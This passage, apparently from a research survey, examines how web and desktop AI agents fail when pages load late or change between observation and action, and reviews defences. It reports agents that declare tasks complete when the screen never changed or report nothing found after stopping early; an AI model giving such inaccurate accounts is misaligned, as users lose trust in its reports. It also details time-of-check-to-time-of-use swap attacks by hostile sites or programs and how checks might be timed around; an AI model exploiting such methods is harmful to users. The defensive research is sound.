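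Most of the saving came from having the model write less, since Agent S3 spent about half its time writing out checks, analysis and plans. Another 16 percentage points came from locating the target with lightweight software instead of the two calls Agent S3 made to another model. This second saving may not carry over to pages that nobody has prepared for.

### When the action itself is no longer right

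In the trading task, the agent reads a buy signal that changes to a sell signal 2 seconds later. Buying is now the wrong action, so the agent has to decide again rather than just update a position or number.

The ticket page has the same problem when the price of F12 goes over budget. An element click still finds the button if it has moved, but it doesn't account for the new price. Some part of the system has to check whether the price change affects the decision and, if so, reconsider it.

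Deciding again works only if the page then stays unchanged until the model finishes. Su and colleagues built a different system, which restarts the model when the screen changes. Their agent failed 21 of 49 tasks in every run, with or without that system. The model took 9.1 seconds per step on these tasks, and the message or game state it needed often changed faster than that.

Chen and Wang also used the trading task to study the last interval, from D to A. They replaced the model with a script that always sent the same order, and changed only when the signal reversed. An order that was right at D became wrong if the reversal came before A. In a second test, they kept the reversal time fixed and varied the delivery time from 0 to 40 milliseconds.

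A check just before D can't catch such a change, but these changes should rarely happen by accident. If a single change falls at a random moment in a 5.3-second gap, the chance that it lands in the last 40 milliseconds is 0.04 / 5.3, or about 0.8%. An attacker can aim for that moment because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, an agent can't check a web page and act on it in one indivisible step.

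### Telling timing apart from misreading and slowness

An agent can also miss a target that never moved. In *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked a model to click a target 90 pixels across. The model recognized the target and had plenty of time, but it failed all 18 attempts, and its clicks landed a median of 229 pixels away. On a changing page, it would be easy to blame such misses on timing. Chen and Wang avoided this mistake by requiring every agent to pass the Paused version of a task before testing that agent on the Live version.

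Dong and colleagues also produced an unusually clear case of a model failing only because it was late. A prompt asked for one of three keys and then disappeared, and they counted wrong keys separately from late ones. When the prompt stayed on the screen for 600 milliseconds, the model pressed the right key in time in 4 of 42 trials. When it stayed for 750 milliseconds, the model did so in 39 of 42. It pressed no wrong keys at either duration.

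Larger tests with newer models show that agents do much better when the environment waits for them, although the tests don't separate the four types of failure. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) ran 100 small visual games at different speeds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of them live, 57% when the games ran 64 times slower, and 75% when each game paused until the model had acted. At the slower speed, a ten-second response takes up only 0.16 seconds of game time. Most of Astra's failures in live play were therefore due to its slow responses, but it still failed a quarter of the games when they paused for each action.

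*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games. Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks when they waited for its response and 14% when they ran live, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. Speed alone was not enough, since a model that responded in under a second succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the live tasks, while the much slower GPT-6 Astra did so on 36%.

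Tang and colleagues also gave the live tasks to 27 people, which allows a nearly fair comparison of people and agents on the same changing pages. People had a success rate of 72.0% in the games, compared with 31.7% for the best agent, but only 7.3% on the web tasks, compared with 52.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

The web result is surprising if one expects watching the screen to be a large advantage. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed time to understand detailed instructions and unfamiliar rules, which the models read quickly. If so, the web tasks mostly measured reading speed. A person buying a ticket on a site they know would have less to read, and the test didn't measure how often such a person would miss a price change. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person would have done better whenever an agent ran out of time.

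### From test tasks to real sites

ChronotopeGym shows how timing failures happen, but it can't show how often they happen. Its tasks are designed to change at the worst moment, and the 100 trials of each task are nearly identical. Results of 0 or 100 out of 100 are to be expected when the delay hardly varies and the balloon always drifts at the same speed. They don't estimate how likely a click is to fail on a shop's website.

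Su and colleagues tested more realistic work by running an ordinary screenshot agent on 100 tasks from OSWorld, which mostly uses desktop programs that stay still. The screen changed between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps. The area around the target changed in only 1.2% of the actions that had a target.

When Su and colleagues switched off their system's last check, the target area changed before 15.9% of such actions on 49 web tasks meant to keep changing, including live dashboards, carousels and games. The gap between 1.2% and 15.9% suggests that the kind of page matters a lot. Neither number is a count of failed clicks, because a button that changes color can still be the right button, and a price that changes at the other end of the line may fall outside the measured area.

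Some of the test's time limits are also shorter than real ones. Dong and colleagues collected 19 documented time limits from real systems. A 4-second notification is quite realistic, since 4 seconds is the default for one common type of pop-up message. But authenticator codes normally last 30 seconds, and the test replaced its code after 2. Using the old code failed every time in the test. If an agent read a real code at a random moment and entered it 5.3 seconds later, the code would have expired about 18% of the time (5.3 / 30), and the agent would fail less often than that on sites that also accept the previous code.

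The tasks also end after one action, while a real agent gets another snapshot afterwards. An agent that opens the wrong page can usually go back. But if its click completed a purchase, the next snapshot may show the mistake too late to undo it.

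## Pages that are still loading when the agent looks

In the button and balloon tests, the snapshot was accurate when the software took it, but the page changed afterwards. The software can also take a snapshot too early, while the page is still responding to the agent's last action.

Suppose someone asks an agent whether there are any refundable fares from Boston to Denver on Friday. The agent fills in a search form and clicks Search. Its software waits for the page to load and then waits one more second, as Google's sample code does. The times are invented.

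| Seconds after the click | On the page | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | A heading, "Boston to Denver, Friday", and a row of filters | Software is waiting |
| 0.8 | Gray bars where the fares will go. The browser signals that the page has loaded | Software starts its one-second pause |
| 1.8 | No change | Software captures a snapshot |
| 3.2 | Eleven fares replace the gray bars. Two are refundable | Model is working on the snapshot |
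| 4.0 | An advertisement loads above the fares and pushes them down | Still working |
| 4.5 | A cookie consent banner covers the bottom of the page | Still working |
| 5.8 | | Replies: "There are no refundable fares on Friday" |

The agent replied that there were no fares, although they had been on the page for 2.6 seconds. A person would have seen the gray bars, guessed that more content was coming, and read the fares at 3.2 seconds. Vardanyan notes that people follow loading indicators and adjust their timing to how quickly a page responds.

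This mistake is hard to catch later because the agent ends the task with a reply. It takes no further snapshot and makes no click that could be checked against the current page. A text snapshot might be even more misleading than an image, because the gray bars are decoration and often have no label. The model would get only a heading and some filters.

Pages arrive in stages because their parts come from different places. The server sends a basic page first, often with placeholders. Scripts then run in the browser and request the data, such as fares. Advertisements and consent banners usually come from other companies' servers and load at different times.

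Agents that fetch a page's code without running its scripts may receive only the empty first stage. The server still returns status code 200, which means success. In tests reported in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026), running the scripts produced the main content for 75% of such empty pages. In a separate browser check, running the scripts still missed content on 6.4% of pages.

### What "loaded" means

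The browser's load event means that the files named in the page's original code have arrived, including images, style sheets and scripts. It doesn't cover data that the scripts request afterwards. In the example, the load event came 2.4 seconds before the fares. Many sites are also single-page applications, which replace part of the page after a click instead of loading a new page, so the click may produce no load event.

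Another common signal is "network idle", meaning that the browser has had no requests in progress for a set time. *WEBSERV* (2025), which describes a system for training web agents, uses half a second. This rule would have worked for the flight search. The request for fares stayed open until 3.2 seconds, so the software could not have taken its snapshot before 3.7 seconds.

The rule does not guarantee fully rendered content, although the paper claims it does. A travel site might check its server every two seconds to see whether the fares are ready, and the software could treat the gap between two requests as the end of loading. Other pages never stop fetching advertisements or live prices, so WEBSERV has a time limit for them and returns an error when it runs out.

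Software can also wait for a particular element, such as the first fare in the list. This is the most precise method if a programmer knows the page. But a general agent visits pages that nobody has prepared it for. Also, if there are no fares, the element never appears, so the software still needs a time limit.

Some developers let the model decide when to wait. The instructions printed in *WebSight* (2025) include "wait for dynamic content when needed", which helps only if the model can recognize when it needs to wait.

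### Too early and too late

Su and colleagues define the ready time as the moment when the change caused by the last action is complete. A snapshot before the ready time is a premature observation. A snapshot after it is a late observation, and the agent has been idle for

time of snapshot − ready time

In the flight search, the page is ready at 3.2 seconds and the snapshot comes at 1.8, so it is premature by 1.4 seconds.

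Software can't find the ready time just by waiting for the page to stop moving. Nothing on the flight page moves between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds, even though the page is unfinished. The fares are there after 3.2 seconds, but the page moves twice more. A page with a clock or a rotating banner never stops moving, so software that waits for it to stop will wait until its time limit.

Observing the page late wastes time and can lose information. If a notice such as "Fare held for 10 minutes" stays up for four seconds and the software waits ten seconds before capturing the page, the agent never sees it.

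### How long agents wait

Researchers have not agreed on how long an agent should wait after an action before looking at the page. Su and colleagues found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld pause from 0 to 10 seconds. Two agents tested on the same tasks may therefore get different scores partly because one looked too soon. In Su and colleagues' own runs with the standard pauses, agents looked too soon in 9.6% of steps.

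The best measurements of the trade-off come from phone apps. Ikeura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WaitLens*, used recordings from Meituan, a large Chinese company that sells food delivery, hotel bookings and other local services. Its testers marked when the screen became ready after each of 3,868 actions. The researchers then worked out what would have happened with different fixed waits:

| Fixed wait | Snapshots taken too early | Average idle time per action |
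| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 71.8% | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 23.6% | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 13.2% | 1.5 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 8.0% | 3.3 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 2.3% | 8.0 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 0.1% | 18.0 seconds |

The last line implies that screens took about 2 seconds on average to become ready. A few took much longer, so a fixed wait has to be long to be safe. Over a task of 30 actions, waiting 3 seconds per action adds 90 seconds and still leaves about four premature snapshots. Waiting 10 seconds adds five minutes, and about half of such tasks would still have at least one premature snapshot if the delays are independent.

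How long an agent should wait also depends on the device and the connection. In a separate sample of 468 clicks on four cheap phones with slow connections, the median ready time was 6.97 seconds. A 5-second wait would have been too short for more than half of those clicks, compared with 8% in the larger set.

These percentages come from apps in a testing system, so they don't apply to a desktop browser on a fast connection. Still, half a second or one second is a short wait for a page that has to fetch search results.

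### Whether the model notices

A premature snapshot does little harm if the model detects that the page is still loading. The model can then wait, which uses one extra step, and the page is probably ready by the time it has generated that decision, several seconds later.

Ikeura and colleagues tested whether models can tell when an app is ready. They showed Qwen3.8-Max, a large general-purpose model, the current screen, the screen before the action and up to four screens in between. It called 75% of the unfinished screens ready, a poor result given that it had more information than most agents get. However, the test images came from only three testing tasks, and some of the "unfinished" screens may have shown enough for an agent to continue.

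The researchers also trained a small model for this job. It did much better, but still classified about a quarter of the unfinished screens as ready. In one of its mistakes, a shop's name and header were visible, but the list of offers and the purchase buttons had not loaded. The page showed no loading symbol, so the gap looked like ordinary empty space. In another, the page looked complete, but then the price of a voucher changed.

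They suggest giving the small model the agent's goal, which indicates what content should appear. An agent searching for fares already has that information, so it could treat a blank area differently from a message such as "No fares match your search". However, some sites show "0 results" while they are still searching.

A model that has learned to allow for unfinished pages can also mistake a real fault for a page that is still changing. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 was checking a countdown with flipping digits. A fault made the page show eight pieces of digits instead of four. The model treated this as a flip in progress and reported no bugs. A second look at the page between flips would have shown the fault.

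### Tests on slow and interrupted pages

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) put software between web agents and their test sites to delay or replace what the agents received. In the network test, the agent waited ten seconds and then got an error page. Reloading was the sensible response. The agents all used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

| Test set | Success without faults | With network errors | With network errors and an instruction to reload |
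| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebArena (copies of typical sites) | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL (copies of well-known sites) | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, agents stopped after about 3 steps instead of 13, often declaring the task impossible. Like the flight agent, they based a final answer on a temporary problem. Telling agents to reload almost completely fixed the problem on one test set but didn't help on another, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

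A visible error page is easier to recognize than a half-empty one. Kara and colleagues created conditions more like the flight search by delaying the scripts, which left buttons or images missing. Agents that controlled the browser through a program called Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay passed 5 seconds, while an agent that used another program, Selenium, got worse only after 30 seconds. But the Selenium agent was also the only one working on live sites, which have many more scripts, so we can't tell from this test whether the program or the type of site made the difference.

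In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-source phone agents on 116 tasks, first normally and then with one of 24 disturbances added to each task. Success for the six agents in the GUI-Owl family fell by 13 to 25 percentage points overall. When the screen froze for a while after an action, their average success fell from 69% to 47%. Judging by the percentages, the freeze result comes from only about twelve tasks. Each agent tried each task once.

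Placeholder screens did less harm than changes such as rotating the display, at least for the largest of these agents. This is only mildly reassuring, because Liu and colleagues set the length of the placeholder screen in agent steps rather than seconds. The test therefore shows whether an agent keeps going until the content arrives, but not whether its usual pause is long enough.

When an action seemed to have no effect, the agents usually tried it again, which hid many short delays. Retrying is fine for opening a menu, but on a slow payment page, a second click could place a second order unless the site guards against it. Some agents instead assumed that the action had worked, carried on with the plan, and declared the task complete even though the screen had never changed.

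*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) interrupted 152 tasks in eight popular Android apps with events such as lost connections, low-battery warnings, permission requests and crashes. Average success across five models fell by 17.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with its success rate falling from 80% to 68%. AgentCPM-GUI-8B's fell the most, from 60% to 27%.

Most of these interruptions were dialogs that needed a response, so the drop is weak evidence about half-loaded pages. A more relevant example came after one of the crashes, when GPT-4o reopened the app, returned to the search page and pressed Search without retyping its query, as if the text were still in the box. A model can act on its memory of a page even when it has a new snapshot, so waiting longer doesn't prevent every error of this kind.

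### Waiting for something to happen

Sometimes the page has finished loading, but the agent still has to wait for an event, such as a new message or a price reaching a target. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 such tasks, each designed to take up to ten minutes, on ten imitation websites. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens and the agent has to keep watching until the end.

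They compared two ways of waiting. With "sleep", the agent chose a number of seconds and then looked again. With "wait_for", the agent described what it was waiting for. Software then read the text of the page every second and called the model only when something new had appeared. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

| | sleep | wait_for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on all 100 tasks | 68% | 75% |
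| Event never happens (20 tasks) | 70% | 95% |
| Watch the page and report (38 tasks) | 76% | 92% |
| Open or change things on the site (42 tasks) | 60% | 50% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Median time from event to completion | 42.3 seconds | 51.7 seconds |

The agent with "sleep" usually slept for only 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all, and each look required another model call, which added to the cost. It also gave up too soon. In some tasks it reported that it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user, even though its job was to keep watching until one arrived. When Maldaner and colleagues extended the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, the agent succeeded 56% of the time with "sleep", at a median cost of $4.65, and 69% of the time with "wait_for", at a median cost of $0.48.

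"Wait_for" did worse on tasks where the agent had to click around the site. A likely reason is that it watches one page, and a message inside an unopened conversation doesn't change the text on that page. It also made almost no difference to the overall success of two weaker models. But it would suit the flight search well, where the software could wait for "a list of fares or a message that there are none" and call the model when either appeared.

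### How often real pages move

The nearest thing to a public record of late-arriving content is Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS), which HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how the web is built, describes as a measure of visual stability. Each unexpected movement gets a score:

share of the visible page affected × distance moved / longer side of the visible page

CLS adds up the scores in the worst burst of movement during a visit. A total of 0.1 or less counts as good.

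Most sites have stable layouts by this measure. *CLS distribution* (2026), which covers 212,308 sites in October 2026, reports a score of 0.00 for the typical site and below 0.03 for three quarters of sites. Only 12.1% exceed the 0.1 threshold. *The State of Web Vitals* (2026), which uses a smaller sample from early in the year, reports the same failure rate and finds that about a quarter of pages shift three or more times.

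Shifts this small matter more to an agent than to a reader, because an agent that clicks where a target used to be could miss it. On a screen 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, a score of 0.03 allows the whole page to jump by 38 pixels, and a "good" score of 0.1 allows 128. Both distances are greater than the width of the calendar cells that gave OpenAI's Atlas so much trouble, which were 24 pixels across.

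CLS also misses most of what went wrong in the flight search because it counts only movement. Fares that fill a space reserved for them score zero, as do a price that changes in place and a banner that covers the page without pushing anything aside. A site can therefore have a perfect score even if its main content arrives three seconds late. Web designers reserve space with placeholders partly to keep this score low. This spares people a page that jumps around as it loads, but it also makes an unfinished page look still.

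## Page changes between the agent's look and its click

A snapshot of a fully loaded page can still be out of date by the time the agent clicks. Security researchers know this kind of fault from operating systems and call it a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw. A program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if it had not changed.

### From files to web pages

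In the classic example, a program has more rights than the person using it. Before writing to a file, the program looks up the file by name to check that the person may change it, then opens it by name. If someone makes the name point to a different file between these two steps, the program opens a file that the person has no right to change.

Jiang and colleagues describe two standard remedies. A program can open the file early and do everything else through that connection, which renaming can't redirect. Or the operating system can check the file and act on it in a single step, so nothing can happen in between.

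A click at screen coordinates can land on the wrong element if the page changes after the agent looks, just as a file name can come to refer to a different file. A click on a specific element is more like using an open file, because it stays with that element. But an open file's contents can still change, and so can the price next to a button. Agents can't currently prevent such changes by checking the page and clicking in a single step, because browsers give outside software no standard way to freeze a page while a model thinks.

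### The formal condition

Jiang and colleagues define the flaw in terms of the page's state. Let s_c be the state when the software takes the snapshot, s_u the state when the action reaches the page, and a the action. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that the action refers to when the page is in state s. The flaw occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to something else. If a chat window opens in a corner of the ticket page, the page has changed but the click still refers to F12's Buy button, so there is no flaw. If seat A3 enters at the top of the list, a coordinate click there refers to F12's button in s_c and A3's button in s_u. (The second half of the condition implies the first, since one action can refer to two different things only if the page has changed.)

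The condition doesn't account for what the user wanted. If F12 goes from $80 to $85, the value behind the click has changed, but a buyer with $90 still wants the ticket. The condition also doesn't fit expired codes well, because the agent types the same digits into the same field and only the website's response changes. Jiang and colleagues judged each test run by whether the agent followed its instruction, such as not buying above the price limit.

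### Three types of change

In a layout change, elements appear, disappear or move. In one test case, the agent has to enter a news site and summarize an article. While the model is working, a subscription box appears on top of the Enter button, so a click meant for the button starts a subscription.

In a data change, the page looks much the same but a value is different. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend up to $600 on a plane ticket, and the page shows a price of $500. The price then rises to $700 before the agent clicks, but the Buy button stays in the same place.

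Expiring state means an action is valid only for a short time. For example, an agent logging in with a one-time password may submit the password after it expires. If every attempt takes longer than the password lasts, the agent can keep requesting new passwords and failing indefinitely.

### Accidents and attacks

The advertisement that appears late on the Forbes home page is an accidental swap. But a site owner who wanted more clicks on advertisements could cause the same swap on purpose, and someone looking at the page would have trouble telling whether it was deliberate.

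For deliberate swaps, Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a website the agent visits. The agent might reach the site through a search result or an advertisement. The attacker can change anything on the site but has no access to the agent's software, model or instructions, and must keep the page working normally for human visitors.

A swap differs from prompt injection, in which a page contains text that the model mistakes for instructions. In a swap, the model reads an ordinary page and makes the right choice, so a filter for hidden instructions detects nothing. Swaps aimed at people exploit a delay of a fraction of a second between looking and clicking, while an agent's delay lasts several seconds.

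### Ten agents on fourteen changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built DynWeb, a set of tests with nine pages that change on a fixed schedule. They also used five real websites that change by themselves.

| Type | Page | Task | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | News site | Enter and summarize an article | A subscription box covers the button |
| Layout | Rotating advertisements | Open advertisement A | B takes its place |
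| Layout | Shop | Buy item A | An advertisement loads and pushes A away |
| Layout | eBay home page | Open promotion A | B takes its place |
| Layout | Amazon home page | Open promotion A | B takes its place |
| Data | Plane tickets | Buy at $600 or less | The price goes from $500 to $700 |
| Data | Shares | Buy if the price is rising | The price drops sharply |
| Data | Shop | Buy an item | It sells out |
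| Data | Auction | Bid if the price is $600 or less | The bid goes from $500 to $700 |
| Data | Yahoo Finance | Report Apple's share price | The price updates every few seconds |
| Data | CoinMarketCap | Report the price of Bitcoin | The price updates every few seconds |
| Data | Google Sheets | Fill in a cell | Another user edits the sheet |
| Expiring state | Login page | Log in with a one-time password | The password expires |
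| Expiring state | CAPTCHA (a test to keep out bots) | Solve it | Time runs out |

The researchers ran ten open-source agents on all fourteen pages. The ten included sample agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and some were general computer agents that can also operate a browser. On the real websites, human observers stopped any run that seemed about to do harm.

Every agent failed on at least two of the three types:

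| Agents | Layout failures | Data failures | Expiring state failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use (element clicks) | 0 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
| The other seven (coordinate clicks) | 5 of 5 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

In total, the agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and page, or 89%. The pages built for the test change while the model is working, so almost any agent that doesn't look again before clicking will fail. The 89% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents fail on ordinary websites.

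Some of the cases also lack safeguards that real sites have. After the agent clicks to buy the plane ticket, the next page doesn't show the new price. Most shops show the total again before payment, which gives an agent another chance to stop. An online shop would also normally refuse an order for an item that has sold out.

The two tasks that require a live price are nearly impossible for a slow agent, because its answer is always several seconds old. A person who read the Bitcoin price and typed it into a message would often fail too. A six-second delay hardly matters to most people who ask for the price.

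DynWeb also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would cause. Jiang and colleagues counted every successful swap as a failure, whether the agent would then have wasted a click or spent $700.

### Why element clicks helped only with layout

An element click becomes a position on the screen only at the last moment, so it follows a button that has moved. Google's *Clicking issues*, a help page for software that lets programs control Chrome, says the software clicks in the middle of the element's rectangle.

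Another element may also cover the button. Selenium's *Understanding Common Errors* describes an error for when a different element would receive the click. With this protection, if a subscription box covers the Enter button, the click fails and the agent has to look at the page again. Jiang and colleagues report that element clicks usually failed in a similar way when the target had disappeared. A failed click delays the agent by a few seconds, which is much better than an unwanted subscription.

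The type of click seems to matter more than the type of snapshot. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed all five layout cases. WebVoyager and Browser-Use receive screenshots as well as text and passed all five. This isn't a controlled comparison, because only three of the ten agents used element clicks and the agents differ in other ways. In a controlled comparison by Chen and Wang, clicks at a moving balloon went from always missing to always hitting when the only change was a more recent position.

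Element clicks can still go wrong if a site reuses an element for something else. For instance, a rotating banner might use a single link for all its promotions, so a click would open whichever promotion was showing at that moment. The banners in DynWeb evidently didn't work this way.

None of this helps when a price or a password changes, because the button or field is still the same element.

An agent may receive the new price in a screenshot but not use it if the page text that comes with the screenshot is slightly older. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, collected 225 elements from 38 live websites whose text in the page structure differed from what was on the screen. Some were stock tickers, clocks and counters that had changed in the seconds between the software capturing the page structure and taking the screenshot. When the text was outdated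 in this way, models gave the old value in up to 88% of cases.

The models could read the images well. In a related test on 120 pieces of web text, Zhang and colleagues changed the value in the page structure but not in the screenshot. GPT-5.4 gave the right value 93% of the time when it had only the screenshot, but when it also had the page structure, it gave the false value 55% of the time. An agent that takes a new screenshot before buying should therefore get the page's current text at the same moment, or it may well rely on the old price.

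### How often a price changes by accident

The chance of an accidental data change depends on how often the page updates. Suppose a price changes every R seconds, and the agent takes its snapshot at a random moment. If the observation-to-action gap lasts Δ seconds, the chance that the price changes during the gap is

Δ / R

as long as Δ is shorter than R. With a price that changes every 30 seconds and a gap of 6.5 seconds, this is 6.5 / 30, or about 22%. These are the results for the two average gaps that Xu measured:

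| Price changes every | Gap of 4.06 seconds | Gap of 6.51 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 81% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 41% | 65% |
| 30 seconds | 14% | 22% |
| 60 seconds | 7% | 11% |

If the changes come at random, an average of 30 seconds apart, the chance for the longer gap is slightly lower, about 19%.

Most of these changes would do no harm. If one change in ten took the price over the buyer's limit, the agent would overspend in about 2% of purchases on a page that updates every 30 seconds. Prices in most shops stay the same for hours or days, so this risk matters mainly for auctions, financial markets and sites where many people compete for the same tickets or rooms.

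The calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses when the page changes. If a shop raised its prices just as agents were buying, the receipt would show the higher price and customers could complain. Extra clicks on advertisements would leave much less evidence.

### Checking the page just before the click

Jiang and colleagues also tested a remedy, which they call pre-execution validation. It works as follows:

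1. When the software takes a snapshot, it switches on two monitors that are built into the browser. One records changes to the DOM, such as new elements, different text or a disabled button. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
2. The monitors run while the model works.
3. Just before sending the action, the software looks at the records.
4. If there are none, it sends the action. If there are any, it cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

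They added this check to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed on all fourteen pages, and ran every page ten times. A page counted as a failure if the swap worked even once. With the check, the agent failed on none of the pages, and each step took less than 0.05 seconds longer.

Adding an instruction to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The model still had only the old snapshot, which can't show that the page has since changed.

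Even with the check, the page can still change between looking at the records and acting, which was a delay of about 0.13 seconds. For a price that changes every 30 seconds, the check lowers the chance of an accidental change before the agent acts from 22% to about 0.4%.

An attacker would have to guess when those 0.13 seconds will come. If the model's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of r seconds, and the remaining exposure lasts w seconds, the best possible chance of success is

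w / r

Jiang and colleagues estimated that planning times varied over a range of about 5 seconds, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. By the same formula, an agent whose timing varies a lot is harder to attack than one that always takes equally long. In practice, attacks succeeded less often than predicted, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed at a fixed time and 3 of 1,000 when it changed at random times. A change that comes too early also sets off the alarm, so repeated attempts would be easy to notice.

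### Stopping is not the same as succeeding

An agent can have a failure rate of 0% without finishing its task, because the rate only counts actions on a changed page. On CoinMarketCap, the price changes every few seconds and the model takes about ten seconds to plan, so the check would probably find a change every time and the user would never get an answer.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other harmless updates can cause false alarms. They evaluated how vulnerable the agents are, whether the check stops the swaps and how much time it adds, but not how often it stops an agent unnecessarily.

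A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a site makes harmless changes at random, every T seconds on average, and the monitors record all of them. The chance that n actions in a row go ahead without an alarm is

e^(−nΔ/T)

If the page makes one harmless change a minute and the gap between the agent's look and its click is 6.5 seconds, about 11% of the gaps will contain a change. A check that stops the agent at every change would interrupt about nine in ten 20-action tasks at least once. A user who gets that many alerts will soon approve them without reading. A more selective check could ignore the advertisement and watch only the price and the button, but the system then needs a way to identify which parts of the page matter.

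The monitors also miss some changes. They can follow the main page and embedded pages from the same site, but not the contents of an advertisement from another company. A seat map drawn on a canvas can change without changing the DOM. The size monitor detects that an element has moved only if the element's size also changed, though when a new advertisement pushes a button down, the DOM monitor should detect the advertisement.

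### Swaps outside the page

An agent that controls a whole desktop also encounters other programs' windows, which a monitor inside a web page can't detect. Xu's April 2026 desktop study, which measured the time between the agent's look and its click, also tested attacks that use these windows.

The attacker in that study is much more powerful than a website owner, whose site can't put a window over another program or alter a different company's checkout page. Xu assumes the attacker is already running a program on the user's computer, for example after the user installed a malicious app or browser extension. Such a program could probably do plenty of harm without an agent.

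Xu's defense, called PUSV, takes a new screenshot just before each click and makes three comparisons with the moment of the snapshot:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click position, using a standard measure of how similar two images are.
- It compares the rest of the screen and stops the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have clearly changed.
- It compares the lists of open windows and looks for new ones with words like "warning" in the title.

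Each row of the table covers 45 trials without the check and 45 with it. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the actions.

| What the attacker added | Clicks redirected without the check | Clicks stopped by the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A notification in a corner | 0 | 45 |
| A warning in the middle of the screen | 0 | 45 |
| A window over the whole screen | 30 | 45 |
| A window over the order button | 45 | 45 |
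| A change to the page that left the image the same | 45 | 1 |

The check stopped all 180 attacks that used windows (the first four rows). This slightly overstates its effect, because half of those trials used notifications and warnings that had never redirected a click. The drop in redirected clicks, from 75 to none, is more informative. The two image comparisons alone would have achieved this, since the list of windows caught nothing that they missed.

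Some of these trials may not test timing alone. Xu describes the warnings as appearing after the screenshot, but when a warning was in the middle of the screen, the agent usually reported that it could not continue. It could hardly have known that from a screenshot taken before the warning appeared.

In the last row, comparing images stopped only one trial in 45, and only because an unrelated animation changed the screen. Invisible layers over a page don't always come from malicious software. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a set of tests with everyday interface faults, includes a transparent layer that imitates invisible advertisements which intercept clicks. Looking at the screen again doesn't help with these layers, but checking which element would receive the click might.

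A website owner gains less from an invisible swap, because the owner already decides what every button does and can mislead both people and agents without a last-moment change. Timing matters more when the page visibly changes, because a person might notice the change and the agent would not.

Xu's check would probably also miss the price increase on the ticket page. Changing $80 to $95 alters perhaps a few hundred pixels, well below 0.2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, which is about 4,100 pixels. If the price is more than 80 pixels from the click position, it falls outside the square that the check compares more closely. Even inside the square, two new digits may be too small a change for the check to detect.

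Harmless changes could easily stop the agent. A new advertisement of a common size, 300 by 250 pixels, would cover 3.6% of that screen, 18 times the limit. An ordinary email notification as large as the one in the test would also stop it.

Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but that is a small sample, and almost nothing moved on the desktop. Zero alarms in 30 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%. Even at a rate of about 5%, false alarms would stop about two thirds of 20-action tasks at least once.

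### A check inside Chrome

A browser can do some of this checking itself. Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, has code for browser agents that compares the live page with the last snapshot immediately before the action. The programmers call this a TOCTOU validation in their comments.

For a coordinate click, Chromium compares the element at that position in the snapshot with the one there now. On the ticket page, it would find A3's button where F12's used to be. For an element click, it checks whether something is covering the element. It has separate error codes for a target that has disappeared, a target replaced by a different element, and a covered target.

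Like an element click, this comparison checks the element but not its text. If F12's price changes but its button stays the same, the click still goes ahead.

The switch for this validation was off by default in one copy of Chromium's code. When it is off, the software mostly records the mismatch and clicks anyway. The default may have changed since, and the released browser may use a different setting.

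One part of the comparison doesn't depend on that switch. If the click position now belongs to a different embedded page, Chromium returns an error and drops the action. Many advertisements are embedded pages from other companies, so this rule might well prevent a misplaced click like the one on the Forbes home page.

### What these tests leave out

Jiang and colleagues require that a malicious page work normally for human visitors, but they didn't test whether people avoid the swap on the DynWeb pages, so we can't tell how much of the 89% failure rate is specific to agents.

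The tests also used older models. Xu tried GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and the change that left the image the same succeeded in 91% to 100% of trials with all three. The window over the order button worked on GPT-4o in only 58% of trials and on Qwen3.6-plus in none. Xu had put the window where Claude clicks, and the other two models avoided it more often because they clicked slightly lower, not because they were more careful.

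A better model would be safer mainly if it were faster. If the gap between the agent's look and its click fell to one second, a price that changes every 30 seconds would change during only about 3% of gaps. But Chen and Wang's tests with Qwen3.8-27B showed that a newer model isn't enough by itself.

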